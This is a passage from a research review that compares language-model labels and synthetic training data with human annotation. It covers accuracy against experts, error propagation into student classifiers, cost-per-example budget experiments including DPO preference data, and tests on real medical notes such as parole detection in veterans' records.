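The models came close to human agreement when comparing functions, and this is the strongest result because the people also agreed well with each other. The models also matched people on the accuracy of summaries, but this is weaker evidence because the people hardly agreed among themselves. The models failed on the warnings even though two people answered that task consistently, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the failure.

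Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4 could replace one rater on every item in seven of the ten tasks without a significant change in overall agreement. They advise against replacing all the raters. They also found a warning sign that a project can check for before paying anyone to label. On the causality and warning tasks, agreement among the three models was low as well (0.39 and 0.12), whereas on the other eight tasks it was at least 0.66.

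Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested language models on labelling that specialists normally do. They drew 200 texts from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, all labelled by expert consensus. Each model received the experts' annotation guidelines but no solved examples. Four were standard models from 2024 and early 2025. The other two, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often the models chose the experts' label.

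| What the label records | Categories | Best standard model | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two names in a financial document | 22 | 67.5% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| Whether a sentence points to looser or tighter monetary policy | 3 | 71.5% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| Type of clause in a contract | 32 | 86.5% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Function of a passage in a court decision | 7 | 47.0% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
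| Role of a passage in a biomedical abstract | 5 | 79.5% | 82.0% | 84.5% |

The models did best on contracts, with 32 clause types, and worst on court decisions, with seven functions, so the number of categories does not explain the difficulty. Asking the standard models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

Tseng and colleagues compared each reasoning model with the best standard model on each dataset, both with and without step-by-step prompting. Only two of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, but this does not show that reasoning doesn't help. With 200 texts, the margin of error on each score is about six points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ahead by 2.5 to 5.5 points on three of the five datasets. A test on several thousand texts might well confirm a small gain, though probably not on the court decisions, where neither reasoning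 model did better than the best standard one.

The researchers also had three models discuss their labels. Each model labelled a text and gave its reasons. If the models disagreed, each one received the others' labels and reasons and labelled the text again, for up to two rounds, and then the majority label was used. Accuracy rose with each round and ended higher than it would have been with a vote on the first answers. But the group often failed to settle on the right label even when one model had started with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, right or wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but not always for the better.

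By the last round, the models agreed almost perfectly on all five datasets, including the court decisions, where no single model had labelled even half of the passages correctly. Agreement between models is useful as a warning sign only when they label independently. After a discussion, it may only mean that the other models adopted one model's labels.

### Why repeated errors do more damage

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 training notes mention only secondhand smoke, so their correct label is "non-smoker". A careless annotator gets one label in ten wrong at random. About 90 of the 100 notes still have the right label, and a student model can learn the correct rule from that majority. It may then label new notes more accurately than the annotator did.

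If a language model instead labels all 100 of these notes "current smoker" and every other note correctly, its labels are also 90% accurate. But every note of this kind in the student's training data now has the wrong label, so the student will label new patients of this kind as smokers too. Labelling ten times as many notes makes the first student more reliable, but it makes the second more confident in its wrong predictions.

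*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) measured this copying on a task of marking names in text. The language model that labelled the training data had also made an error at the same place in 79% of cases where the student missed a name entirely, 81% where it marked only part of a name, and 55% where it put a name in the wrong category. Not all of this overlap is copying, because some places are hard and two models could fail there independently. Still, the student appears to pick up the labelling model's tendency to skip certain names more reliably than its confusions between categories.

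Experiments that scatter errors at random may therefore make machine labels look safer than they are. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites NoiseBench, another test of marking names in text, where real errors by experts, crowdworkers and language models were considerably harder for student models to handle than simulated ones.

The damage also goes beyond the average score. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa on labels from two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each classifier five times, varying only the randomness in training. The table gives each classifier's average macro-F1 and the share of test texts given the same label in all five runs.

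| Dataset | F1, human labels | F1, 3B labels | F1, 7B labels | Same in all runs, human labels | Same in all runs, 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| Shop products | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 | 95.2% | 69.4% |
| Political manifestos | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 82.0% | 30.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 88.5% | 77.5% |

Machine labels barely reduced performance on film reviews. On the manifestos and tweets, they lowered F1 by about 19 points, even with the larger labelling model. Accuracy fell less, by 12 and 7 points, because the losses were concentrated in rare categories. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both the labelling model and the model trained on its labels were weak on these categories.

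The instability would matter to anyone whose record the student classifies. With the 7B labels, fewer than a third of the manifesto texts kept the same label when the researchers retrained the student. The average score does not show this, because the student misclassifies different texts each time. Students trained on machine labels also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew, as one would expect if more data repeated the remaining errors.

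Lu and Smith tried two ways of replacing some of the 7B labels with human ones. The first was to replace the labels the Qwen model was least certain about. This barely helped, and it slightly lowered accuracy on shop products and tweets. The second was to ask the model for each label several times, with different examples in the prompt, and use a human label wherever the answers changed. This raised macro-F1 from 60.6 to 78.0 on the manifestos and from 56.5 to 74.1 on the tweets, close to the scores with only human labels.

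Their summary of these repairs is more pessimistic than their results. They write that the repairs recover 60% to 75% of the loss and do not stabilise the student. On the three harder datasets, however, the repeated-prompt method recovered 68% to 94%, depending on the dataset and score. On products and manifestos, though not on tweets, it also returned the share of unchanged predictions to the level seen with human labels. The method requires extra model calls and human labels, and it cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

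### Stronger labelling models in 2026

Qwen2.5 models of this size were weak labellers even in 2025. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5-122B to label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. They trained four encoder models on 3,800 comments with either crowdworkers' labels or machine labels. With GPT-5.2's labels, macro-F1 was within half a point of the score with crowdworkers' labels on three encoders and 3.4 points higher on the fourth. With Qwen3.5's labels, it was lower than with crowdworkers' labels on all four, by up to 3.3 points.

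The researchers then had GPT-5.2 label the whole pool, which gave 24,774 training comments. Three of the four encoders scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher than they had with human labels, and the fourth scored 2.2 points lower. GPT-5.2's labels for the pool cost $28, compared with $316 for the 3,800 crowd labels.

The human-labelled training set was a fairly weak baseline, because only one crowdworker labelled each comment, while the test labels came from a majority of at least three. Training labels from several people, or from experts, might have given better results.

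The wording of the task mattered too. The annotators and the models answered two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays them negatively. When GPT-5.2 had to make a single overall judgement instead, student models trained on 3,800 of its labels scored 1.8 to 5.0 points lower. Even with the two questions, both models' rates of marking comments about border control as hostile were about 50 percentage points higher than people's, although too few comments were about border control to affect the overall scores.

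Students trained on machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. The share of mistakes made with over 90% confidence was 2% to 14% with human labels, 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. A moderation team that sends only uncertain cases to a person would catch fewer of these mistakes.

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared expert labels with labels from Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, for deciding whether a tweet describes a specific threat. With 1,497 training tweets each, models trained on the expert labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher than models trained on Llama's labels. Giving the models trained on Llama's labels 11,451 tweets cut the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Those models then scored between 92.4 and 93.3, hardly above the 92.3 that Llama itself had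 scored on a separate sample of expert-labelled tweets.

Labels from a model that is poor at the task can be worthless. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, trained an encoder model to read a description of a software flaw and list the attack techniques the flaw makes possible. Experts had labelled 1,207 flaws. Qwen3.5-122B, which was supposed to supply training labels for the encoder, agreed with the experts at a micro-F1 of only 0.39, slightly below the 0.41 that the encoder reached after training on the expert labels.

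Bonhomme and Dulaunoy added machine-labelled flaws to the expert-labelled ones instead of replacing them. Adding 984 of them lowered the student's macro-F1 from 0.177 to 0.151, because it got worse at rare techniques. Expert labels were still helping at that point, since going from 243 expert-labelled flaws to 972 had raised macro-F1 from 0.114 to 0.177.

The researchers nearly reached a different conclusion. In one training run, the machine labels appeared to do harm. Averaged over five runs, the labels appeared to help the student rank the right techniques near the top, but a repeat showed that the five runs without them had been unlucky. Small checks of the labelling model were also misleading. Its agreement with the experts was 0.47 on 30 flaws but 0.39 on 121.

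Keeping only labels on which several models agree may raise quality, but the evidence is limited. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which concerns international accounting standards, a student model trained on 4,930 pairs that three models had labelled unanimously did about as well as one trained on 1,616 human-labelled pairs. In one comparison on accounting rules that the student had not met in training, it scored 48% with the machine labels and 32% with the human labels, but the test set has only 25 such rules, so this is a difference of four rules.

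### When the experts disagree

All these comparisons treat human labels as correct. Suppose two equally careful doctors choose the same category for 80% of notes. If one doctor's labels are the standard, the other doctor scores 80%, and so would a language model that labelled as well as either of them. The model would seem to fall 20 points short even though it had reached expert level. Tseng and colleagues recruited no new experts, so there is no second expert's score to compare with the models' 74% on monetary policy.

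Language models tend to make more errors on texts that human labellers disagree about. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) had language models label passages of privacy policies that three law students had already labelled. The models were right on 81.3% of the passages where the students had been unanimous and 57.7% of the rest. In the TikTok study, an expert labelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

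Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, go further and argue that human labels should not automatically take priority. They took labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and had three doctoral students and 13 models label 100 texts for each task. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that the people also disagreed about. Clearer instructions raised agreement for both the people and the models.

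The three doctoral students were the researchers themselves and were not specialists in all 14 subjects. They also wrote the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, which might have favoured the models, although the main findings held on three studies with original, more detailed instructions. The border-control comments show that a model can agree with people as often as people agree with each other overall, and still be wrong in the same direction on one subject. A student model trained on its labels copies that kind of error.

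Labels that match human quality may still not be good enough to train on. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of how writers express evaluations, a language model was more accurate than trainee linguists and about as good as a senior researcher. But overall agreement was so low that the study concludes neither the human nor the machine labels are reliable enough to train a classifier.

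## Experiments that hold the budget fixed

Most of the comparisons so far gave student models the same number of examples of each kind. But a project usually has a fixed budget, which buys many more machine-made examples than human-labelled ones. How many more depends on the price ratio, which is the cost of one human-labelled example divided by the cost of one synthetic example or machine label. At a price ratio of 100, the money for 50 human-labelled examples would buy 5,000 synthetic ones.

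### Early comparisons at equal cost

*Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared student models trained on human labels with student models trained on the same dollar amount of labels from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, across nine tasks. For film-review sentiment, $1.10 of GPT-3 labels produced as good a model as 250 human labels, which cost $27.50 at 11 cents each. At small budgets, GPT-3's labels cost 50% to 96% less than human labels for the same score. At large budgets, human labels produced better models because they were more accurate.

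Splitting the budget between GPT-3 and people did better still, for instance when people corrected GPT-3's lowest-confidence labels. But Wang and colleagues reported the best score over several splits, prompt lengths and weightings, so the mixtures had more chances to score well by luck.

*Distill or Annotate?* (Kang, Xu and Ritter, 2023) compares spending on human labels with spending on rented computing time. The researchers fine-tuned T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, on human labels, then used its outputs on unlabelled texts to train T5-Small, which has 60 million. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, after an initial 5,000 human labels, $101 of computing brought T5-Small to 74.2% accuracy. Reaching 74.0% by buying more human labels cost $1,032. Buying all the remaining labels (about 100,000) for $12,899 raised accuracy to 76.9%.

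Human labels were not always the better buy at large budgets. For writing paraphrases, $245 of computing produced a better student model than nearly 50,000 human examples. At small budgets, human labels were sometimes the better buy because fine-tuning T5-XXL used up most of the money.

### Preference data on budgets from $100 to $13,000

GPT-3 and T5 are far behind current models. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) makes the equal-cost comparison with newer models. The students are chat models instead of classifiers, and they train on preference pairs. Each pair has three parts: a prompt, two possible responses, and a record of which response a person or a model preferred.

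The students learn from each pair in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, and trains the student to write the preferred response when it receives the prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then uses the rejected response as well. It compares the student with a frozen copy of itself made after the fine-tuning:

Δ = log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))

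loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to a response, and p₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how far the student may move from the copy. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss. At the start, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, Δ rises to log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63.

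*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) found that DPO alone did little to teach small models to solve school mathematics problems step by step, even with 10,000 examples. Results improved by 15% to 20% when less than a tenth of the budget was spent on supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

Banerjee and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, three open models that had been pretrained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to act as assistants. The two tasks were answering questions helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from 2024, generated the data. It took on a random persona, wrote both sides of a conversation or a whole Reddit post, and then produced two candidate responses. A judge model, Qwen-3-32B, chose between them.

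The human data for helpfulness came from three existing collections, HelpSteer3, Anthropic HH and SHP, and the human data for summaries came from the TL;DR collection. The data is called "human" mainly because people chose between the responses. In HelpSteer3 and Anthropic HH, people compared answers in the style of an AI assistant.

The researchers priced a human pair at $1.30, a synthetic helpfulness pair at $0.0102 and a synthetic summary pair at $0.0194. They trained students on both kinds of data with budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and on human data alone with a budget of $13,000.

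| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Almost all of the price of the synthetic data comes from judging the text. Generating the helpfulness set cost $15.56, including the half of the conversations that the researchers discarded, while judging it cost $1,052.67. For the summaries, generation cost $12.64 and judging cost $2,111.78. Judging was expensive because the model judged each pair 32 times, writing a justification each time, and the majority verdict became the label. A single verdict would have matched the majority about 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summaries. A project that could accept the extra errors would pay less than a twentieth as much per pair by using one verdict.

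### Fast gains from synthetic data, slow gains from human data

Another model, gpt-oss-20b, scored the students by comparing their responses with reference responses to 2,048 test prompts. A student's win rate is the share of comparisons in which gpt-oss-20b chose the student's response.

On helpfulness, most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. The Llama and Qwen students then levelled off, while the Olmo student's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. Over the same step, the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest tracking that share during training as a warning sign, since it requires no judge model.

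Students trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The researchers tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could have caught up anywhere in that range.

On summaries, human data never caught up. The best synthetic set gave the Llama student a win rate of 72%, and $13,000 of human data gave it 59%. Small human sets even did harm to Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well before training:

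| TL;DR pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Much of the early gain from synthetic data may come from learning the format. Before training, the models' summaries averaged 469 tokens, while those of students trained on synthetic data averaged 92. Under the instructions for gpt-oss-20b, a summary as long as the post fails. A few thousand examples may be enough to teach a model to be brief and stop, which would also explain why further examples added so little.

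The training schedule may explain part of the human data's slow start. Each step went through the data twice, in batches of 16, so 76 human pairs gave about 10 updates to the student's weights per step, while 9,800 synthetic pairs gave about 1,200. Wang and colleagues tried up to 20 passes over their data. More passes over the small human sets might have improved the student, though Qwen's results suggest they could also have made it worse.

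### Mixing the two, and a human source that did harm

Banerjee and colleagues also split $13,000 between the two kinds of data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human pairs. Even 1% of the budget buys about 12,700 synthetic helpfulness pairs, more than the 9,900 human pairs that the other 99% buys. In nearly every case, training on the mixture gave a lower score than training on the better source alone. The Llama student's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons after training on mixtures, a smaller share than after training on either human data alone or the best synthetic set.

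Those mixtures contained at least 95% as many human pairs as the $13,000 human set, so the added synthetic pairs seem to have done harm. This can happen when training gives every example equal weight regardless of its source. Students trained on the mixtures also wrote the shortest summaries, averaging 37 tokens, compared with 92 for synthetic data and 213 for human data, so they apparently learned a style from the combination that students don't learn from either source alone.

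This is consistent with Ashok and May's finding that a few human examples can improve a synthetic training set. Their finding suggests adding perhaps $260 worth of human pairs to a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic ones. Banerjee and colleagues tested only $13,000 mixtures and left small, targeted additions to future work.

Human data also varied a lot in quality. Students trained on SHP scored below the untrained models in all three model families. SHP's creators inferred preferences from Reddit votes instead of having people label helpfulness. They counted a comment as preferred if it scored higher than another comment on the same post despite appearing later. Votes also reward humour and visibility, and forum comments do not read like an assistant's answers. The gap remained when the researchers kept only four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post, and pairs in which one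 comment had more than twice the other's score.

### A small generator, a model as evaluator and an estimated price

The synthetic results levelled off at the quality that an 8-billion-parameter generator from 2024 could supply, and much stronger generators were available by late 2026. Even if a stronger generator had been priced 20 times higher, the helpfulness set would have cost about $1,360 instead of $1,070, because judging accounts for most of the cost. The student models were also small, and human data could catch up at a quite different point for larger ones.

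On 50 helpfulness comparisons, the evaluator agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and with another 76% of the time, about as often as the two agreed with each other (80%). On summaries, the two researchers agreed with each other on only 60% of comparisons, and chance agreement would be about 50%. The summarisation results therefore show which summaries gpt-oss-20b prefers, but are weaker evidence of which ones people would prefer. The prompt for labelling the synthetic summaries also shares much of its wording, including three of the criteria, with the prompt for grading the students. This overlap may have favoured the synthetic data.

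The synthetic sets were also designed to resemble the datasets that supplied the test prompts, including in text length. HelpSteer3 examples averaged 1,052 tokens, while those in Anthropic HH, the source of the helpfulness test, averaged 180. But resemblance alone was not enough, since students trained on Anthropic HH did worse than those trained on HelpSteer3.

The human price of $1.30 comes from a different kind of project. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations in which they tried to make a chatbot misbehave. After each message they sent, the workers chose the more harmful of two replies, so the price covers writing a conversation and making several choices.

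Paying people only to choose between two responses costs less. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.67 per human preference label, based on the rates of a Google labelling service. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives 6.3 yuan, or just under a dollar, for a pair judged by three people. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at all the prices they checked, from $1.00 to $1.60. Even at $0.67, the 10,000 human pairs would have cost $6,700, almost seven times the largest synthetic budget. Professional annotation may cost more than any of these figures. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the companies Scale AI and Translated hired and managed its annotators and took steps to stop them from using language models.

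The German TikTok study, which used human test labels, provides better evidence on small budgets. Hakimi and colleagues spent $44 on 530 human labels, choosing the comments where the student model's predictions were least certain, and $28 on GPT-5.2 labels for the whole pool. Compared with training on the human labels, training on the GPT-5.2 labels raised macro-F1 by about 5 to 7 points for three of the four encoder models and gave about the same score for the fourth.

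### When a human example is the better buy

Human-labelled examples are a better buy than synthetic ones when the price ratio is below the exchange rate. Suppose the exchange rate is 88, meaning one human example improves a student as much as 88 synthetic ones. Human examples are then the better buy if they cost 50 times as much as synthetic ones, but not if they cost 200 times as much.

The figure of 88 comes from Ashok and May's average for WANLI, 17,671 synthetic examples for 200 human ones. Combining it with Banerjee and colleagues' prices gives the following costs for the same improvement:

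| What the project buys | Price per example | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human examples | $1.30 | $260 |
| 17,671 synthetic examples, helpfulness price | $0.0102 | $180 |
| 17,671 synthetic examples, summary price | $0.0194 | $343 |

At the helpfulness price, the price ratio is 127, which is above 88, so synthetic data is cheaper. At the summary price, the ratio is 67, so human data is cheaper. This comparison is only an illustration, because it combines an exchange rate for checking claims with prices for preference pairs. The exchange rate is also uncertain. At the summary price, the middle half of the WANLI estimates gives costs of $188 to $445, so either kind of data could be cheaper. At the median exchange rates for Ashok and May's other datasets, human examples are cheaper on FairyTaleQA at both prices, and synthetic ones are cheaper on ROPES and FEVER.

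Human annotation becomes more cost-effective if a human example costs less than a certain number of times as much as a synthetic one. Ashok and May reverse this condition, writing that human annotation becomes more cost-effective if a synthetic example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one. Their figures for WANLI also give a multiple of about 88 at the mean and 85 at the median, not 73.

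The exchange rate also changes as a dataset grows. On Ashok and May's fitted curve, y = a0 + a1 log(x), one more synthetic example adds about a1/x points to the score, so each one is worth less than the one before. If a human example adds g points, the exchange rate is

g / (a1/x) = gx / a1

which rises in proportion to the size of the synthetic set. Setting it equal to the price ratio R gives the size at which a project should switch to human examples:

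x = R × a1 / g

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a1 is 4, 200 human examples add 3 points (so g is 0.015), and the price ratio is 100. The switch then comes at about 26,700 synthetic examples. The formula is a simplification, because human examples also become less valuable as their number grows, but it shows why synthetic data can be the better buy at first and human data later.

Published price ratios vary widely:

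| Source | What is being priced | Human | Machine | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Film-review label, GPT-3 | $0.11 | $0.0023 | 48 |
| Kang and colleagues | Labelled sentence from a lab protocol, GPT-3.5 | $0.26 | $0.046 | 6 |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Preference label | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | TikTok comment label, GPT-5.2 | $0.0832 | $0.00108 | 77 |
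| Banerjee and colleagues | Helpfulness pair | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Summary pair | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |

Falling model prices are only part of the reason. Kang and colleagues put 32 solved examples in every prompt, which made each label expensive, while Wang and colleagues' cheapest prompts had two. A project can therefore change its price ratio a good deal by shortening prompts or asking for fewer votes.

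### Costs outside the price per example

A human-labelled test set can cost more than the training labels. Hakimi and colleagues spent $416 on human labels and assign $316 of it to the 3,800 training comments. But each training comment had one annotator, while each of the 1,200 test comments had three or six. The test set therefore took 4,350 of the 8,150 judgements, or about $222 if each judgement cost the same. A project that bought only its training labels from GPT-5.2 would still need that test set, and would pay about $250 instead of $416. That saves 40% overall, much less than the percentage saved on each training label.

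Most of these calculations omit staff time. Kang and colleagues treat engineers' salaries as a fixed cost, and Wang and colleagues leave out the work of choosing prompts. Hakimi and colleagues exclude design costs for both people and models because both received the same guidelines. That is fair in their case, but generating whole texts takes more preparation. Banerjee and colleagues had to strip out stock opening phrases, repair mislabelled speakers and remove near-duplicates before they could use their synthetic conversations.

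Computing time adds to the cost, because larger training sets take longer to process. Banerjee and colleagues' experiments used about 9,650 hours on graphics chips that Kang and colleagues priced at $1.875 an hour, or about $18,000 in total. That is around $90 for each of the roughly 200 training runs, nearly as much as the smallest data budget.

Someone also has to check the model's labels. In a worked example on financial news, Hugging Face's *Synthetic data* (2024) describes correcting mistakes in the model's labels after less than an hour of reading. Some texts had no clear answer, and on others the reader agreed with the model rather than the experts. For specialised texts, this checking would require an expert.

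Contracts can rule out using a model to generate training data. Hugging Face reported in February 2024 that OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using its models' outputs to train competing models. The legal force of such terms was unclear, but a small model that replaces paid requests to a large one might count as competition. Hugging Face used Mixtral, an open model whose licence allowed this use. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so developers need to read the current ones before generating data.

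For medicine and law, the largest unknown is what experts charge. All the human prices above are for crowdworkers or general labelling services. Wang and colleagues say that expert labels often cost more, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* lists expert pay among the costs it leaves out, but neither gives a rate. A label costs the annotator's hourly rate multiplied by the time the label takes, and both are likely to be higher for experts. Hakimi and colleagues paid £9 an hour, about $12, and their annotators needed about 10 seconds per judgement in the main round. Labelling a discharge summary of 874 words, the average in the smoking dataset, might take four minutes, which would cost 80 cents at the crowdworkers' rate and $8 for a doctor at a hypothetical $120 an hour.

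At $8, an expert label would cost about 410 to 780 times as much as a synthetic example at Banerjee and colleagues' prices, although synthetic summaries of that length would cost somewhat more. That ratio is higher than any of Ashok and May's median exchange rates. If those rates held for hospital notes, synthetic data would be the better buy for most of a training set. But they come from Wikipedia sentences, fairy tales and other general reading. A generator may imitate hospital notes badly, in which case one expert-labelled example could be worth many more synthetic ones. The hospital would need expert labels for its test set anyway, and 500 of them would cost $4,000, nearly twice what Banerjee and colleagues paid for about 110,000 synthetic summary pairs.

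## Tests on real medical records

Tests on private hospital records are a stricter check on synthetic data because they largely avoid leaked test sets. Medical researchers have run many such tests because they have strong reasons to want synthetic data. In *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted 59 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2020 and April 2025, that used language models to generate biomedical data.

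Privacy is one reason to use synthetic medical records. Hospitals face limits on sharing real patient records, and they cannot safely publish a model trained on them because it might reproduce parts of them. Many hospitals have too little computing power for a large model but train small ones on site. *Measuring the gap* describes this for software that removes identifying details from notes.

Some of what hospitals look for is also rare. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *SynthEHR-eviction* that words related to eviction appear in fewer than one in 1,000 records in MIMIC, a large public collection of US hospital notes. An annotator would have to read thousands of notes to find a handful of cases. In the same study, labelling 8,000 notes by hand took 33 hours. When GPT models did most of the writing and labelling, people spent less than 6 hours checking and correcting.

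### Parole and probation in veterans' notes

In *Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection*, Mitra, Druhl and colleagues (2026) trained student models without any real notes or human labels. They wanted to find patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs who were on parole (released early from prison under supervision) or on probation (supervised by order of a court instead of imprisoned). The department's records have no field for either status, but staff mention it in their notes.

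GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 10,014 short excerpts. It labelled each one as parole, probation or unclear, and recorded whether the text affirmed or denied that status and whether the status was past, current or future. A program then removed excerpts that were too similar to others, which left 8,266. It measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

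GPT-4.1 then labelled the remaining excerpts independently. The researchers kept an excerpt if the two models agreed on the status and on whether the text affirmed it. If the models disagreed only about the time, the researchers used GPT-4.1's answer. This left 7,579 excerpts, 5,305 of them for training. Two experts reviewed the 1,517 excerpts in the synthetic test set, and their labels matched the machine labels 90% of the time.

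Experts labelled the 293 notes in the real test set as parole (92), probation (84), or unclear/neither (117). The table shows macro-F1 on both test sets.

| Model | Synthetic test | Real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| Keyword rules that allow for negation | 60.7 | 77.6 |
| Logistic regression, trained on synthetic data | 89.9 | 55.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained on synthetic data | 95.5 | 29.9 |
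| Clinical RoBERTa, trained on synthetic data | 96.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on synthetic data | 95.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on synthetic data | 96.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 30 synthetic examples in the prompt | 91.7 | 87.2 |

Clinical RoBERTa, an encoder model adapted to medical text, matched a Llama model more than 60 times its size on the synthetic test, but on real notes it did little better than a program that always gives the same answer. A hospital that ran only the synthetic test would reasonably choose the encoder because it is far cheaper to run.

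The Llama student did much better, but it scored only four points above the keyword rules. Its 1.3-point lead over the much larger model with zero-shot prompting was not statistically significant. The synthetic examples were more useful in a prompt than as training data. Thirty of them, combined with chain-of-thought prompting, raised the 70B model's score by seven points, and using 60 gave no further gain.

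Real notes can be harder than synthetic ones, even for a model that has not been trained on synthetic text. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 99.0% accurate on synthetic breast cancer reports but found only 87.7% of the annotated details in real ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 93.8% and 61.8%. These are different measures, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But harder notes probably don't explain why the encoders' scores fell so sharply in the parole study, because the keyword rules and the 70B model with zero-shot prompting both scored higher on the real notes than on the synthetic ones. With 30 synthetic examples in its prompt, the 70B model scored lower on the real notes, but only by 4.5 points.

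A more likely cause is the format of the training data. Almost every synthetic example was a single sentence, averaging 15 words, while the real notes averaged 729 words. To run the trained students on these notes, Mitra and colleagues split each note into overlapping three-sentence passages, about 18 per note, and combined the predictions. Most passages in a real note have nothing to do with the law, and a training set written about parole and probation probably contained few like them. If a student wrongly flagged one irrelevant passage in 20, and a single flag were enough to label the whole note, it would mislabel about 60% of notes with 18 irrelevant passages. Training on longer and more varied excerpts might have helped the encoders a good deal, though the Llama and Qwen students handled the same mismatch.

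The choice of real notes probably favoured the keyword rules. The researchers found at least half of the notes with a search that included the words "parole" and "probation". They left out notes that denied either status, though about a quarter of the synthetic examples were denials. Notes in everyday use would also include phrases such as "academic probation", so the rules' score of 77.6 may be too high.

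No student model was trained on real notes, so the study cannot show how much was lost by using synthetic data. It also gives no score for Llama 3.1 8B before training, so it is unclear how much of the model's final score came from training on the synthetic examples. The amount of data clearly mattered for this model, which scored only 62.1 when trained on half of the examples. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.4 with half and 79.4 with all of them.

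### Psychiatric symptoms in Colombian notes

In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) trained 11 open models on real Spanish-language notes from a psychiatric hospital in Manizales, Colombia. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist had marked every phrase in 2,000 documents that expressed one of 136 concepts, such as guilt, hopelessness or aggression. The researchers used 1,477 of these documents for training and 358 others for testing, and scored the 109 concepts that appeared often enough.

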